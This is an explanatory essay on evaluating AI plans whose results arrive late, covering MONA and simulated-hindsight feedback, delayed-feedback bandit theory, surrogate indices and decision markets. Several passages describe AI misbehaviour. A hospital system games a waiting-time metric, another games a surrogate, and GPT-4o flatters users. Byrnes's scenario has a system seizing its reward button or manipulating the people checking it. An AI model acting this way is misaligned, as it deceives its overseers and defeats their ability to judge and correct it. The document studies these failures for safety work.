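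### Hindsight feedback or foresight feedback?

Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, think hindsight feedback is the wrong choice for very capable systems. They accept that it addresses misleading answers, but argue that judging by outcomes, even simulated ones, rewards a system for steering towards outcomes that only look good. In the hospital example, a simulation would show the manager the short recorded waits that result from holding back confirmations, and the manager would approve the definition that makes this trick possible.

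*Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should learn, takes the opposite view. It argues that a system judged by outcomes rather than by a person's approval has no one to flatter, so it can exploit only the gap between the outcome and its measurement. That gap is small when the question is whether a television has 8K, but in the hospital case it is large enough to allow the whole deception.

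The two methods protect against different failures:

| | One misleading answer | A trick that takes several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight approval with MONA | Earns reward if the evaluator believes it | Later steps give no incentive to set it up |
| Simulated hindsight | Earns less if the simulation reveals the truth | Earns reward if the simulated result looks good |

Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacks less dangerous because developers can limit how much a system can do in one step. This is a good argument for agents that carry out actions themselves, but it is much weaker for chat assistants, where a single persuasive answer could lead someone to stop taking their medication and misleading answers are already common.

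Liang and colleagues expect better world models to make feedback more reliable, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the AI system itself completes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary training. A cruder simulator at least gives the system no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Both views can be right, because a more accurate simulator is better at exposing a false claim about a television but also lets a system that keeps acting in it discover more tricks that would work in reality.

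Developers could combine the methods, since MONA changes which rewards count towards a step and RLHS changes what the evaluator sees. But Farquhar's loan experiment with a frozen copy of the model combined them in one way, and the hack came back. The choice of method depends largely on who acts after the rated step. Liang's chatbot has no later step to prepare for once the shopper decides. So developers might use simulated hindsight for advice that people act on, and foresight approval for steps that an AI system will follow up itself.

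Even that division leaves a gap, because a system can also steer the people who act on its advice. If it recommends measuring waits from the confirmation date, hospital staff under pressure to meet a target may start holding back confirmations without further prompting. The system would then earn reward for its recommendation if the simulation included the staff.

The manager might catch this by watching the whole simulated run instead of looking only at the final waiting times, though a few delayed confirmations would be easy to miss among thousands of appointments.

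## Waiting for the real outcome before giving the reward

A developer can avoid a simulator's errors by carrying out the plan and holding back the reward until the results are in. For the hospital timetable, that means waiting two years and then counting how many chronic patients still come. The manager no longer has to predict the results. But the system goes two years without correction, and a single score at the end does little to show which decisions to change.

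### Sharing one score among many choices

*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a result. The simplest training methods give every choice in an episode the same credit. Good choices turn up more often in successful episodes, so over many episodes they receive more credit than bad ones.

Suppose the hospital's system makes 100 yes-or-no choices over the two years, picking each option half the time, and each choice adds a point to the final score or subtracts one. Any single choice makes a difference of 2 points, while the other 99 add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. The developer needs about 400 complete two-year runs for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With 10,000 choices, the number is about 40,000. The same runs provide evidence about every choice at once, but no developer has 400 comparable hospitals to practise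 on. A Go program can learn from wins and losses alone because it can play millions of games in a few days.

The usual remedy is a *value function*, a network that predicts the final score from the situation at each step. If its prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.4 when the system starts sending patients to whichever doctor is free, training can penalise that decision immediately. But a value function has to learn from finished runs, and until there are enough of them, it will miss the same late effects as the manager does.

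### One bit at the end of a long task

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that long tasks also yield less information for the computing power they use. A language model learning to predict text receives up to 16 bits of information per token early in training and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, it receives at most one bit per episode. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for an episode of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for an episode of a million. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of computation than text prediction does.

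A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, and only when the success rate is 50%. At 99%, success is expected, so the score provides about 0.08 bits on average. Finer scores can provide more, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them.

Ord notes that these are upper limits, and that some bits are far more useful than others. Knowing whether a plan worked is usually more useful than knowing the wording of a hasty comment on a website. Progress since then also suggests that the shortage is less serious than it sounds, at least where computers can check the results. Ord guesses that the shortage makes models narrower, so that they improve greatly at what they train on and less at everything else.

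A long task is also different from a long wait. An agent might write a business plan in an hour and learn a year later whether the plan made money. Waiting uses no computing power, so Ord's ratio is no worse than for any other hour-long task. A developer could also run thousands of such plans at once, but extra computers can't shorten the year-long wait.

### What delay costs in theory

Learning theorists measure the harm from delay using *regret*, the total reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the single option that turns out best. In a *bandit problem*, the learner chooses one of K options in each of T rounds and sees only that option's result. Suppose the hospital chooses between two timetables every week for ten years, so K is 2 and T is 520. Each week's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the manager learns it a year later, a delay (d) of 52 rounds.

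Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost depends on how stable the world is. In a *stochastic* problem, each option's results vary randomly around a fixed average. Their method stores results as they arrive and passes them to an ordinary learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm wants a result that isn't there yet, the learner keeps choosing that option until one arrives. The expected regret is then at most:

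- R₀ + Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂ + … + Δ_K G_K

Here R₀ is the algorithm's expected regret without delay, Δᵢ is how much worse option i is on average than the best option, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results for option i outstanding at once. If one timetable is worse by 0.2, the delay adds at most 0.2 × 52, or 10.4 points, which is what the hospital would lose by using the worse timetable for one year. This limit stays the same however long the hospital keeps choosing.

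In an *adversarial* problem, the rewards can change in any way, including the worst way for the learner. For a constant delay of d rounds, the method of Joulani and colleagues runs d + 1 copies of the algorithm in turn, so that each copy receives the result of its last choice before it chooses again. If the regret without delay is at most f(T), the regret with delay is at most (d + 1) × f(T / (d + 1)). For good bandit algorithms f(T) is roughly √(KT), so the bound with delay is roughly √((d + 1)KT). *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) improved this bound to √((K + d)T) and proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

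For the hospital, the formulas give 32 without delay, 235 with the older bound and 168 with the better one. The formulas leave out constants, so only the comparison means much. Under the better bound, a year's delay makes the worst-case regret about five times as large. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for varying delays, √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays.

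Making more decisions in the same period doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the better bound by T gives an average regret of √(K/T + d/T) per decision. If a thousand hospitals pool their results, K/T almost vanishes. But with a one-year delay over ten years, d/T stays at one tenth because d and T both grow a thousandfold.

In a stable world, then, waiting is practical for anyone who will face the same choice for long enough. But waiting is harder in AI training than the theory suggests. The theory assumes that every result arrives labelled with the decision that produced it, which removes the problem of credit assignment. It caps the loss in each round, which rules out irreparable damage. It also keeps the list of options fixed, whereas AI developers often replace a system before its long-run results arrive.

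### A score for last year's system

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly AI systems are improving, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates them. METR rates each system by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. On largely software tasks, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. A score that arrives after a year judges a system whose task length is about a tenth of its successor's. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, their successors will be doing 270-hour tasks, nearly seven working weeks, by the time the first year's results come in. After a two-year wait, the task lengths would differ by a factor of about 100.

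The trend is fairly solid as a description of METR's tests. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Changing a doubling time of 3.6 months by 10% either way gives a ratio between about 8 and 13 after a year. METR's human testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

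Real work is messier, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites figures from OpenAI and Google showing that their systems complete much shorter tasks inside the companies than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. At OpenAI, task length also grew much more slowly between June and October. But even if task length doubles every seven months, the rate Ord cited in 2025, a successor a year later would complete tasks more than three times as long.

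How useful an old score is depends on what we learn from it. If the hospital learns that chronic patients leave when they lose their doctor, that fact about patients will help to train or judge any later system. A finding about how last year's system tended to take shortcuts goes out of date much sooner, because its successor may no longer take them or may do so in subtler ways.

Slow feedback may already be limiting some AI abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. However, a good research direction is both hard to define and slow to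 confirm, so this evidence can't show how much of the weakness comes from delay.

### Can a system do well without long-run training?

Delay matters less if a system can handle long projects without ever training on their results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith observes that someone can eventually check whether a business strategy made money, but that training on such signals may take a lot of calendar time and examples may be scarce. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, quotes this passage and rejects it. He argues that people notice bad work sooner or later, which is a form of evaluation. For example, a company with a poor head of marketing will see that new customers have stopped coming. Byrnes makes exceptions for bridges, where failure may be distant and catastrophic, and for alignment research.

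Byrnes also thinks long-run training is unnecessary, because people reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings. Carlsmith asked whether Byrnes meant that developers would give AI systems the long-term goal of winning human approval, which would work for most things but not for alignment, because nobody can penalise a system that has already taken over. Byrnes replied with an example in which he gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if he can later withdraw $1 billion. Before pressing it, he will wait a year while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing. A system that can plan ahead and has the goal of getting the button pressed will try to build an honest business, even though it never trained on building one.

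Byrnes is right that a late reward can guide behaviour before it arrives if the system expects and wants it, but relying on this is worrying. Byrnes himself expects the approach to make trillions of dollars and then end in catastrophe, because a capable enough system could seize the reward button or manipulate the person holding it. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem on control incentives implies that the system would also have a reason to control anything else that affects the year's results, including the accountants.

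People don't always notice bad work. The hospital's chronic patients would leave one at a time without explaining why, and the manager might blame a new clinic across town. The moon landings are also a weaker example than they seem, because engineers got plenty of quick feedback on parts of the project before attempting the whole. They tested the engines on the ground, and crews flew around the moon before anyone landed.

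Alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo debated how well training on quick feedback would generalize to slow outcomes. Ngo distinguishes measurements that are practical to train on from those that are useful only for checking whether a deployed system is doing a good job. Training needs a measurement for each of many thousands of attempts, but a developer needs to study a deployed system only once and can watch it for a year. Ngo expects whole academic disciplines to study the effects of the most powerful systems. He argues that these systems would not have learned to game such studies because they would never have trained on the results.

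Christiano expects the two kinds of measurement to be closer together, because developers will design their training to produce systems that do well in the later studies. He also thinks the remaining gap may be small. If training can cope with delays from one second to one month, a factor of over two million, then two years is only another factor of 24. Ngo replies that longer tasks are often different tasks. Reducing reported crime within ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over a year. Christiano thought there was close to a 50% chance that sufficiently long-run outcomes would be too expensive to train on.

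Ngo's argument about gaming is the stronger one, as long as developers seldom act on the slow measurement. If they study ten finished systems for a year and keep the best, they gain about 1.5 standard deviations on average, which is weak pressure compared with thousands of training updates. But a measurement they seldom act on also does little to improve the system. It can still warn them of problems, and the warning is more useful the sooner it comes. Users' reactions revealed GPT-4o's flattery within two days of its full release, but developers would discover an effect that takes two years to appear only after releasing several more models.

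### Training on outcomes that are already known

Developers could avoid the wait by training models on past plans. Christiano thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. A developer could take a model whose training text ends on a certain date, show it a plan made after that date along with documents from when the plan was made, and ask it to predict what will happen. The outcome is already on record, so the reward can follow in seconds.

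The more recent a model's training text, the shorter the forecasts it can practise. In December 2026, a model whose text ends in January 2026 can practise on at most 11 months of outcomes it hasn't read about. To practise ten-year forecasts, it would need text that ends by December 2016, and would miss everything written since. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have trained models on text from before 1913, but these have only about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and are far less capable than current models.

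Outcomes can also leak into training in less obvious ways. A search tool may return an old web page that someone updated last month. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a question asks whether one particular hospital closed its walk-in clinic, its author probably read about the closure. Leaks like these make test scores too high, but they do more damage in training because they reward the model for spotting hints instead of for foresight. Spotting hints is useless for judging a plan whose outcome nobody knows yet.

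The method works for near-term events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. The model matched or beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in accuracy and was better calibrated. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak et al., 2025) generated questions from news reports and let the model search only a fixed archive of articles, so that it could not find the outcomes in later pages. Its 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial ones. Vivalt's 2026 results on economics experiments, described earlier, suggest that general-purpose models can also forecast the effects of actions whose results they have not read.

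That last kind of forecast is closest to what an evaluator needs, but there are few past examples to train on. A hospital's records show what happened under the timetable it adopted, but not what would have happened under the one it rejected. Wen and colleagues' pairs of research methods avoided this problem because other people had tested both methods in each pair. When only one option was tried, a model trained on past outcomes may learn that successful hospitals tend to adopt a certain timetable and wrongly treat the timetable as the cause of their success.

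### Paying people late

Employers and funders face the same delay with people, and some wait before they pay. Banks often hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if the deals behind it go bad. Waiting has an advantage here that it lacks in ordinary AI training, because a banker who expects to lose a bonus in five years can behave differently today, while a model doesn't change in response to a delayed score until it arrives.

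The evidence that long-term pay improves decisions is mixed. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), Flammer and Bansal studied shareholder votes on tying executives' pay to long-term results. They compared companies where such proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, since the two groups should be nearly alike in other respects. The companies that passed them went on to invest more in innovation and perform better. But in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did no better in the financial crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders'. The executives had not sold their shares beforehand and lost a great deal of money, so they apparently didn't see the crash coming. Late pay can make people care about distant results, but it doesn't help them predict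 those results.

*Retroactive public goods funding* applies the idea to projects that benefit everyone, such as free software. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the team behind a related network called Optimism proposed it in 2021. They argued that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Optimism has since run several rounds, and in the third it divided 30 million of its own tokens among 501 projects. Judging past work was still laborious, with fewer than 200 voters facing more than 600 applications, and Optimism later moved to narrower rounds that relied more on usage data. Many recipients would have done the work anyway, and there was no comparison group, so the rounds provide little evidence that the prospect of a later reward leads to better projects.

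People who build such projects also need money in the meantime. Under the original proposal, investors can pay for the work early in return for a share of the eventual reward. The investors must judge the project before its results are known, as an evaluator does when giving foresight feedback, but they lose their own money if they judge badly.

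## Early measurements used in place of late outcomes

A cancer trial may need many years to show whether a drug helps people live longer, but doctors can often see within months whether tumours are shrinking. A *surrogate* is an early measurement that people use in place of a late outcome. People use engagement as a surrogate when judging feeds, and passing tests when judging code. A surrogate lets the evaluator measure something now instead of forecasting, but someone still has to predict that the early measurement will lead to the late outcome.

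### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out when that prediction is safe. The first condition, *surrogacy*, comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. Once we know someone's early measurements, also knowing which treatment they received must not help us predict their late outcome. In practice, the treatment has to affect the late outcome only through the early measurements. The second condition, *comparability*, requires the link between early and late results in old data to hold in the new trial too. The trial must also compare similar groups, which random assignment provides.

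If these conditions hold, the procedure has three steps:

1. Use old records that contain both early and late results to learn how to predict the late outcome. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Run the new trial until the early measurements are in, and calculate the index for each participant.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the predicted late effect.

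Suppose the hospital wants to know how many chronic patients will still be coming two years after it changes the timetable. It uses attendance at a three-month check-up as a surrogate. In old records, 80% of patients who attended the check-up were still coming two years later, compared with 30% of those who missed it. The hospital randomly assigns patients to the old or new timetable, and 70% of those on the old one and 90% of those on the new one attend the check-up.

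| Timetable | Attended check-up | Predicted to stay two years | Actually stay, if losing their doctor drives patients away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% | 65% |
| New | 90% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% |

The index predicts a gain of 10 points, 21 months early. The last column adds a direct harmful path, in which the new timetable sends patients to whichever doctor is free. This lowers each patient's chance of staying by 20 points, whether or not they attended the check-up. The true effect is then a loss of 10 points, but the three-month figures do not change.

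A surrogate can also fail without a direct path from the action to the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that greatly increases engagement among subscribers who were unlikely to cancel anyway, but slightly reduces it among those who were close to cancelling. Total engagement rises, but more people cancel. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

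### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Athey and colleagues set the late results aside and tried to predict them from early measurements, using the relationship between the two among 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

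The simplest approach is to assume that the early effect will last. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of how companies estimate long-run effects, calls this an "autosurrogate". With six quarters of data, this approach gave an estimate of 11.7 points, almost twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded. The surrogate index, which used employment, earnings and welfare payments over the same six quarters, gave an estimate of 6.1 points.

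This result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the six early quarters were also part of the 36-quarter average the index had to predict. The index gave 1.1 points with only one quarter of data, and nobody in Riverside could have known after 18 months that six quarters were enough. Most of the precision also comes from the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

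Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of surrogates that have worked for particular kinds of programme. This would help someone evaluate another job-training scheme, but it would help much less with a kind of plan nobody has tried.

*Estimating long term treatment effects* tested the index on nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive late effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early data missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Predicting late outcomes more accurately in the old data did not seem to reduce the bias, so a better prediction model may not make up for effects missing from the early data.

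Companies have an advantage here because they run many similar experiments and can check old predictions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by their raw revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that the company would gain more from running many short tests than it would lose from the index's mistakes.

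### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress those beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients. For 1,727 of them, they found a drug that suppressed the irregular beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. Judged by the early measurement, suppression of irregular beats, treatment had therefore already succeeded in every participant before the main trial began.

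After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped giving both drugs. A later trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early because of extra deaths.

The researchers could not explain exactly how the drugs killed people. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that patients in both groups had similar rates of arrhythmias and other heart problems, and that those on the drugs were more likely to die from them. This is consistent with the drugs harming patients directly, in a way that a count of irregular heartbeats would miss. Safety data from the early 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm problems, but only a trial that counted deaths settled the question.

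### Teachers and tutors

Schools often judge teaching by students' results on the next exam. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared those results with how students did in later courses. They studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. All sections of introductory calculus used the same syllabus and exams, and the instructors shared the marking, so no instructor could help their own students by marking generously. The students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus.

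Instructors whose students did best in calculus tended to have students who did worse in later courses. The correlation between instructors' rankings on the two outcomes was −0.68. Student evaluations also favoured instructors whose students did worse later. The instructor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh on calculus results. Senior academics' students did worse in calculus than junior lecturers' students but better in later courses.

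The effects were small, and the negative relationship was not statistically significant in Carrell and West's main model. The data are better evidence that immediate results predicted later ones poorly than that good exam results did harm. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced instructors may have taught more closely to the exam, which every instructor could see in advance.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a similar reversal with AI. They ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, students practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books. They then took an exam with no help. These scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, combine the control group's averages with the estimated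 effects in the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*:

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and reduced exam scores by 17%. Students often just asked it for the answer, and they did not notice that they had learned less. A developer choosing between the chatbot and nothing on the basis of practice scores or students' opinions would have wrongly chosen the chatbot. A developer choosing among all three options by practice scores would have picked the tutor, which did no measurable harm.

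The exam came at the end of the same session, so a second measurement was enough to detect this reversal, without any foresight. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports the same pattern in trials with 1,222 people. Participants also gave up more easily once they no longer had the AI.

An early measurement can also be too pessimistic. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week after they had practised maths. During practice, students with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. But when the software also required them to master each exercise before moving on, they did slightly better on the later test, although the gain was only marginally significant.

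### Approving cancer drugs provisionally

Some institutions use surrogates but require a later check. For example, under its accelerated approval programme, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a cancer drug on the basis of tumour shrinkage if it considers the shrinkage "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", as *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* explains. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trials fail.

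Ian Liu and other researchers followed up 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of a drug. After more than five years, 20 had been shown to improve survival or quality of life, 19 had not, and 7 still had no results, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024). Later results confirmed the surrogate in about half of the cases that had them. Relying on it may be a reasonable risk for patients who would die before a longer trial ended. A trial can also miss a real survival benefit, for instance if patients in the control group later switch to the drug.

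The later check often relies on surrogates again, as it did for 29 of 48 approvals that the FDA made permanent. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. The FDA counted 51 of them as verified, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence of longer survival.

Checks on these approvals can also come late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reported that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline. When approvals based on trials without a control group were withdrawn, it took five years on average. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that Congress has since given the FDA more power to act quickly.

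### Updating an estimate while waiting

An evaluator can use early measurements to estimate a late outcome, then correct the estimate while waiting for the outcome itself. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, designed a system that recommends podcasts to increase listening over the following 60 days. It learns from older podcasts how listening in the first days relates to the 60-day total. It then estimates each new podcast's total and revises the estimate as more days of data arrive.

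Suppose that podcasts average 10 days of listening per user over the 60 days, with a standard deviation of 5 between podcasts. Data from a new podcast's first week give an estimate of 16 days, but such estimates have a typical error of 5. The system weights the average and this estimate equally and predicts 13 days. After a month, the data give an estimate of 12 days with a typical error of 2, so the system relies mostly on the data and predicts 11.7. It also tracks the uncertainty of each estimate and keeps trying podcasts that might turn out to be very good.

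This worked better than relying on early listening alone or waiting the full 60 days. A longer paper, also called *Impatient Bandits* (2025), analyses how much such early signals help. The more they reveal about the final outcome, the less the delay reduces performance. This kind of system is eventually updated with the real outcome, unlike a surrogate index that nobody checks. If people listen to a podcast for a week and then stop, its estimate falls.

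Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, ranks videos with a related approach, described in *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It combines immediate reactions, related viewing later in the session, and time spent on the same creator's videos over seven days. The window is seven days because interest usually levels off by then and a longer window would slow down training. The late outcome is still a measure of viewing, so it remains a surrogate for whether the videos are good for people.

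### Why rewarding a surrogate weakens it

People come to trust most surrogates while nobody is trying hard to improve them. In the hospital's old records, patients who attended the check-up had mostly decided to keep seeing their doctors, so attendance was a good sign that they would stay. Suppose a system is rewarded for raising the surrogate index. It could let patients keep their own doctor, which raises check-up attendance from 70% to 80%. The index correctly predicts that the share of patients who stay will rise by 5 points. Or it could phone everyone repeatedly the week before, which raises attendance to 95%. The index predicts a gain of 12.5 points, but the calls only bring people in once, and no additional patients stay.

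Once the system chooses the calls, attendance becomes a worse sign of who will stay, because many of the people who come never meant to return. The share of attenders who stay for two years falls from 80% to about 67%. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising, where clicks predict purchases while adverts are informative, but stop predicting them once advertisers turn to clickbait.

Hard optimisation also magnifies existing mistakes. Athey and colleagues show that the error from a mistaken link depends on how wrong the link is and how far the action moves the surrogate. Suppose we assume that attending the check-up makes patients 50 points more likely to stay, but the true figure is 20. A change that raises attendance by 2 points then looks 0.6 points better than it is, while one that raises it by 25 points looks 7.5 points better. A surrogate that is good enough for comparing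 modest changes can therefore be badly misleading for a system that pushes it as high as it can.

Reward models have this weakness too, because they learn what people prefer from answers written before the training they guide. The RLHF penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits the damage but also rules out some real improvements.

Using several surrogates makes cheating harder. Clickbait raises clicks but not the time people spend on the seller's website, so an index that includes both is harder to game. In education, Carrell and West cite a proposal to write entirely new questions for every exam, so that teachers can't coach students on the old ones. The hospital could also measure how often patients see the same doctor, but only if someone has already realised that this matters.

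## Prediction markets conditional on a decision

A surrogate index leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to measure. The hospital's receptionists may know that chronic patients come to see one doctor, but the three-month attendance figures don't show it. A prediction market gives people like them a reason to share what they know, because anyone who knows something the current price doesn't reflect can make money by trading on it.

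Suppose the hospital issues a contract that pays one cent for every percentage point of chronic patients still attending two years from now, so it pays 65 cents if 65% stay. Traders can buy and sell the contract in two markets, one conditional on the hospital adopting the new timetable and the other on it keeping the old one. After the decision, the organisers cancel all trades in the market whose condition wasn't met and refund the traders. If the contract trades at 70 cents in the new-timetable market, a receptionist who expects 55% of patients to stay under that timetable can sell contracts there and expect to gain 15 cents on each if the hospital adopts it. Sales like this push the price down. If the prices settle at 55 cents for the new timetable and 65 for the old, the manager has a forecast of the plan's effect without needing to understand why patients would leave.

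The economist Robin Hanson proposed such *decision markets* in 1999. The examples in his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, include betting on a company's share price if it dismisses its chief executive, and on war deaths if troops are moved. He later extended the idea to government and called it *futarchy*. Voters and their representatives choose a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on its future value with and without each proposed policy. A policy becomes law if the price is clearly higher with it than without it.

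Futarchy splits the evaluator's job into defining a good outcome and predicting which action will produce it. The hospital manager knew what a good hospital was but couldn't tell which timetable would produce one. In a decision market, traders make that prediction. The measure of a good outcome has to be right, though, because traders have no reason to consider anything it leaves out.

### How a harmful policy can look better

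A conditional price forecasts what will happen *if* a government adopts a policy, which may differ from what the policy causes. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong, with welfare at 100, or weak, with welfare at 60. A policy lowers welfare by 5 in both cases. The government adopts it 80% of the time in strong years, when money is plentiful, and 20% of the time in weak ones.

| | Welfare in a strong year | Welfare in a weak year | Chance of a strong year, given the decision | Market price | Average if the choice were the same every year |
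|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the policy | 95 | 55 | 80% | 87 | 75 |
| Without it | 100 | 60 | 20% | 68 | 80 |

The price with the policy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87, and the price without it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68. The policy does harm but looks 19 points better than no policy. The traders have priced the contract correctly, because it is worth 87 on average in the years when the bet counts. Anyone who sold it for 75 because they knew the policy was harmful would lose money.

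A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made this point with an imaginary market on whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. In the example, the choice of president does not affect the chance of an attack, which is 2 in 7. But the fate of North Korea's leader is linked to both the election and the attack, so the market prices imply a chance of 1 in 3 under Clinton and 1 in 4 under Bush. The post's preferred remedy was to commit in advance to choosing the president by market price alone.

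Hanson had long recommended something similar. He calls the problem *decision selection bias* and argues, in a piece of that name, that it arises only when the people deciding use information that the prices don't contain. If traders already knew that the economy was strong, the prices would be 95 and 100, and the harmful policy would lose. Hanson therefore wants organisers to let insiders trade, to announce the exact time of the decision, and preferably to let the prices determine it.

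### A test with two coins

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that letting prices determine the decision doesn't solve the problem, because traders still expect other people's trades to reveal something before the market closes. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price and voids bets on the other.

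A user of Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, set up a market on two coins and arranged to reveal a day before closing whether coin B was the heads kind or the tails kind. Coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, but traders had reason to pay more for coin B. They would win if B was the heads kind, and if it was the tails kind, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. Coin B's price soon rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

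Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone decides. The early prices were misleading, but by the time the market closed, everyone knew about coin B and the prices were right. Waiting for the announcement gives heads about 84% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6), more often than flipping either coin at once. Dynomight had already described a harder version in which the market might close on any day without warning, so traders never know whether the announcement will come first. For that case, Hanson suggests holding a fresh market just before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options.

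That deals with public announcements, but a later form of the objection doesn't need one. Suppose each trader has a private hint about the economy, and they all expect an expensive monument to be approved only when most of the hints are good. Approval would then be a sign of a good economy, so traders will pay more for contracts conditional on approval. Their bids make approval more likely when the economy is good, which confirms what they expected. Similarly, traders might cause a useful rescue package to be rejected because passing it would confirm that a crisis was coming. The bias would be worst when knowledge is scattered among many people, which is also when a market is most useful.

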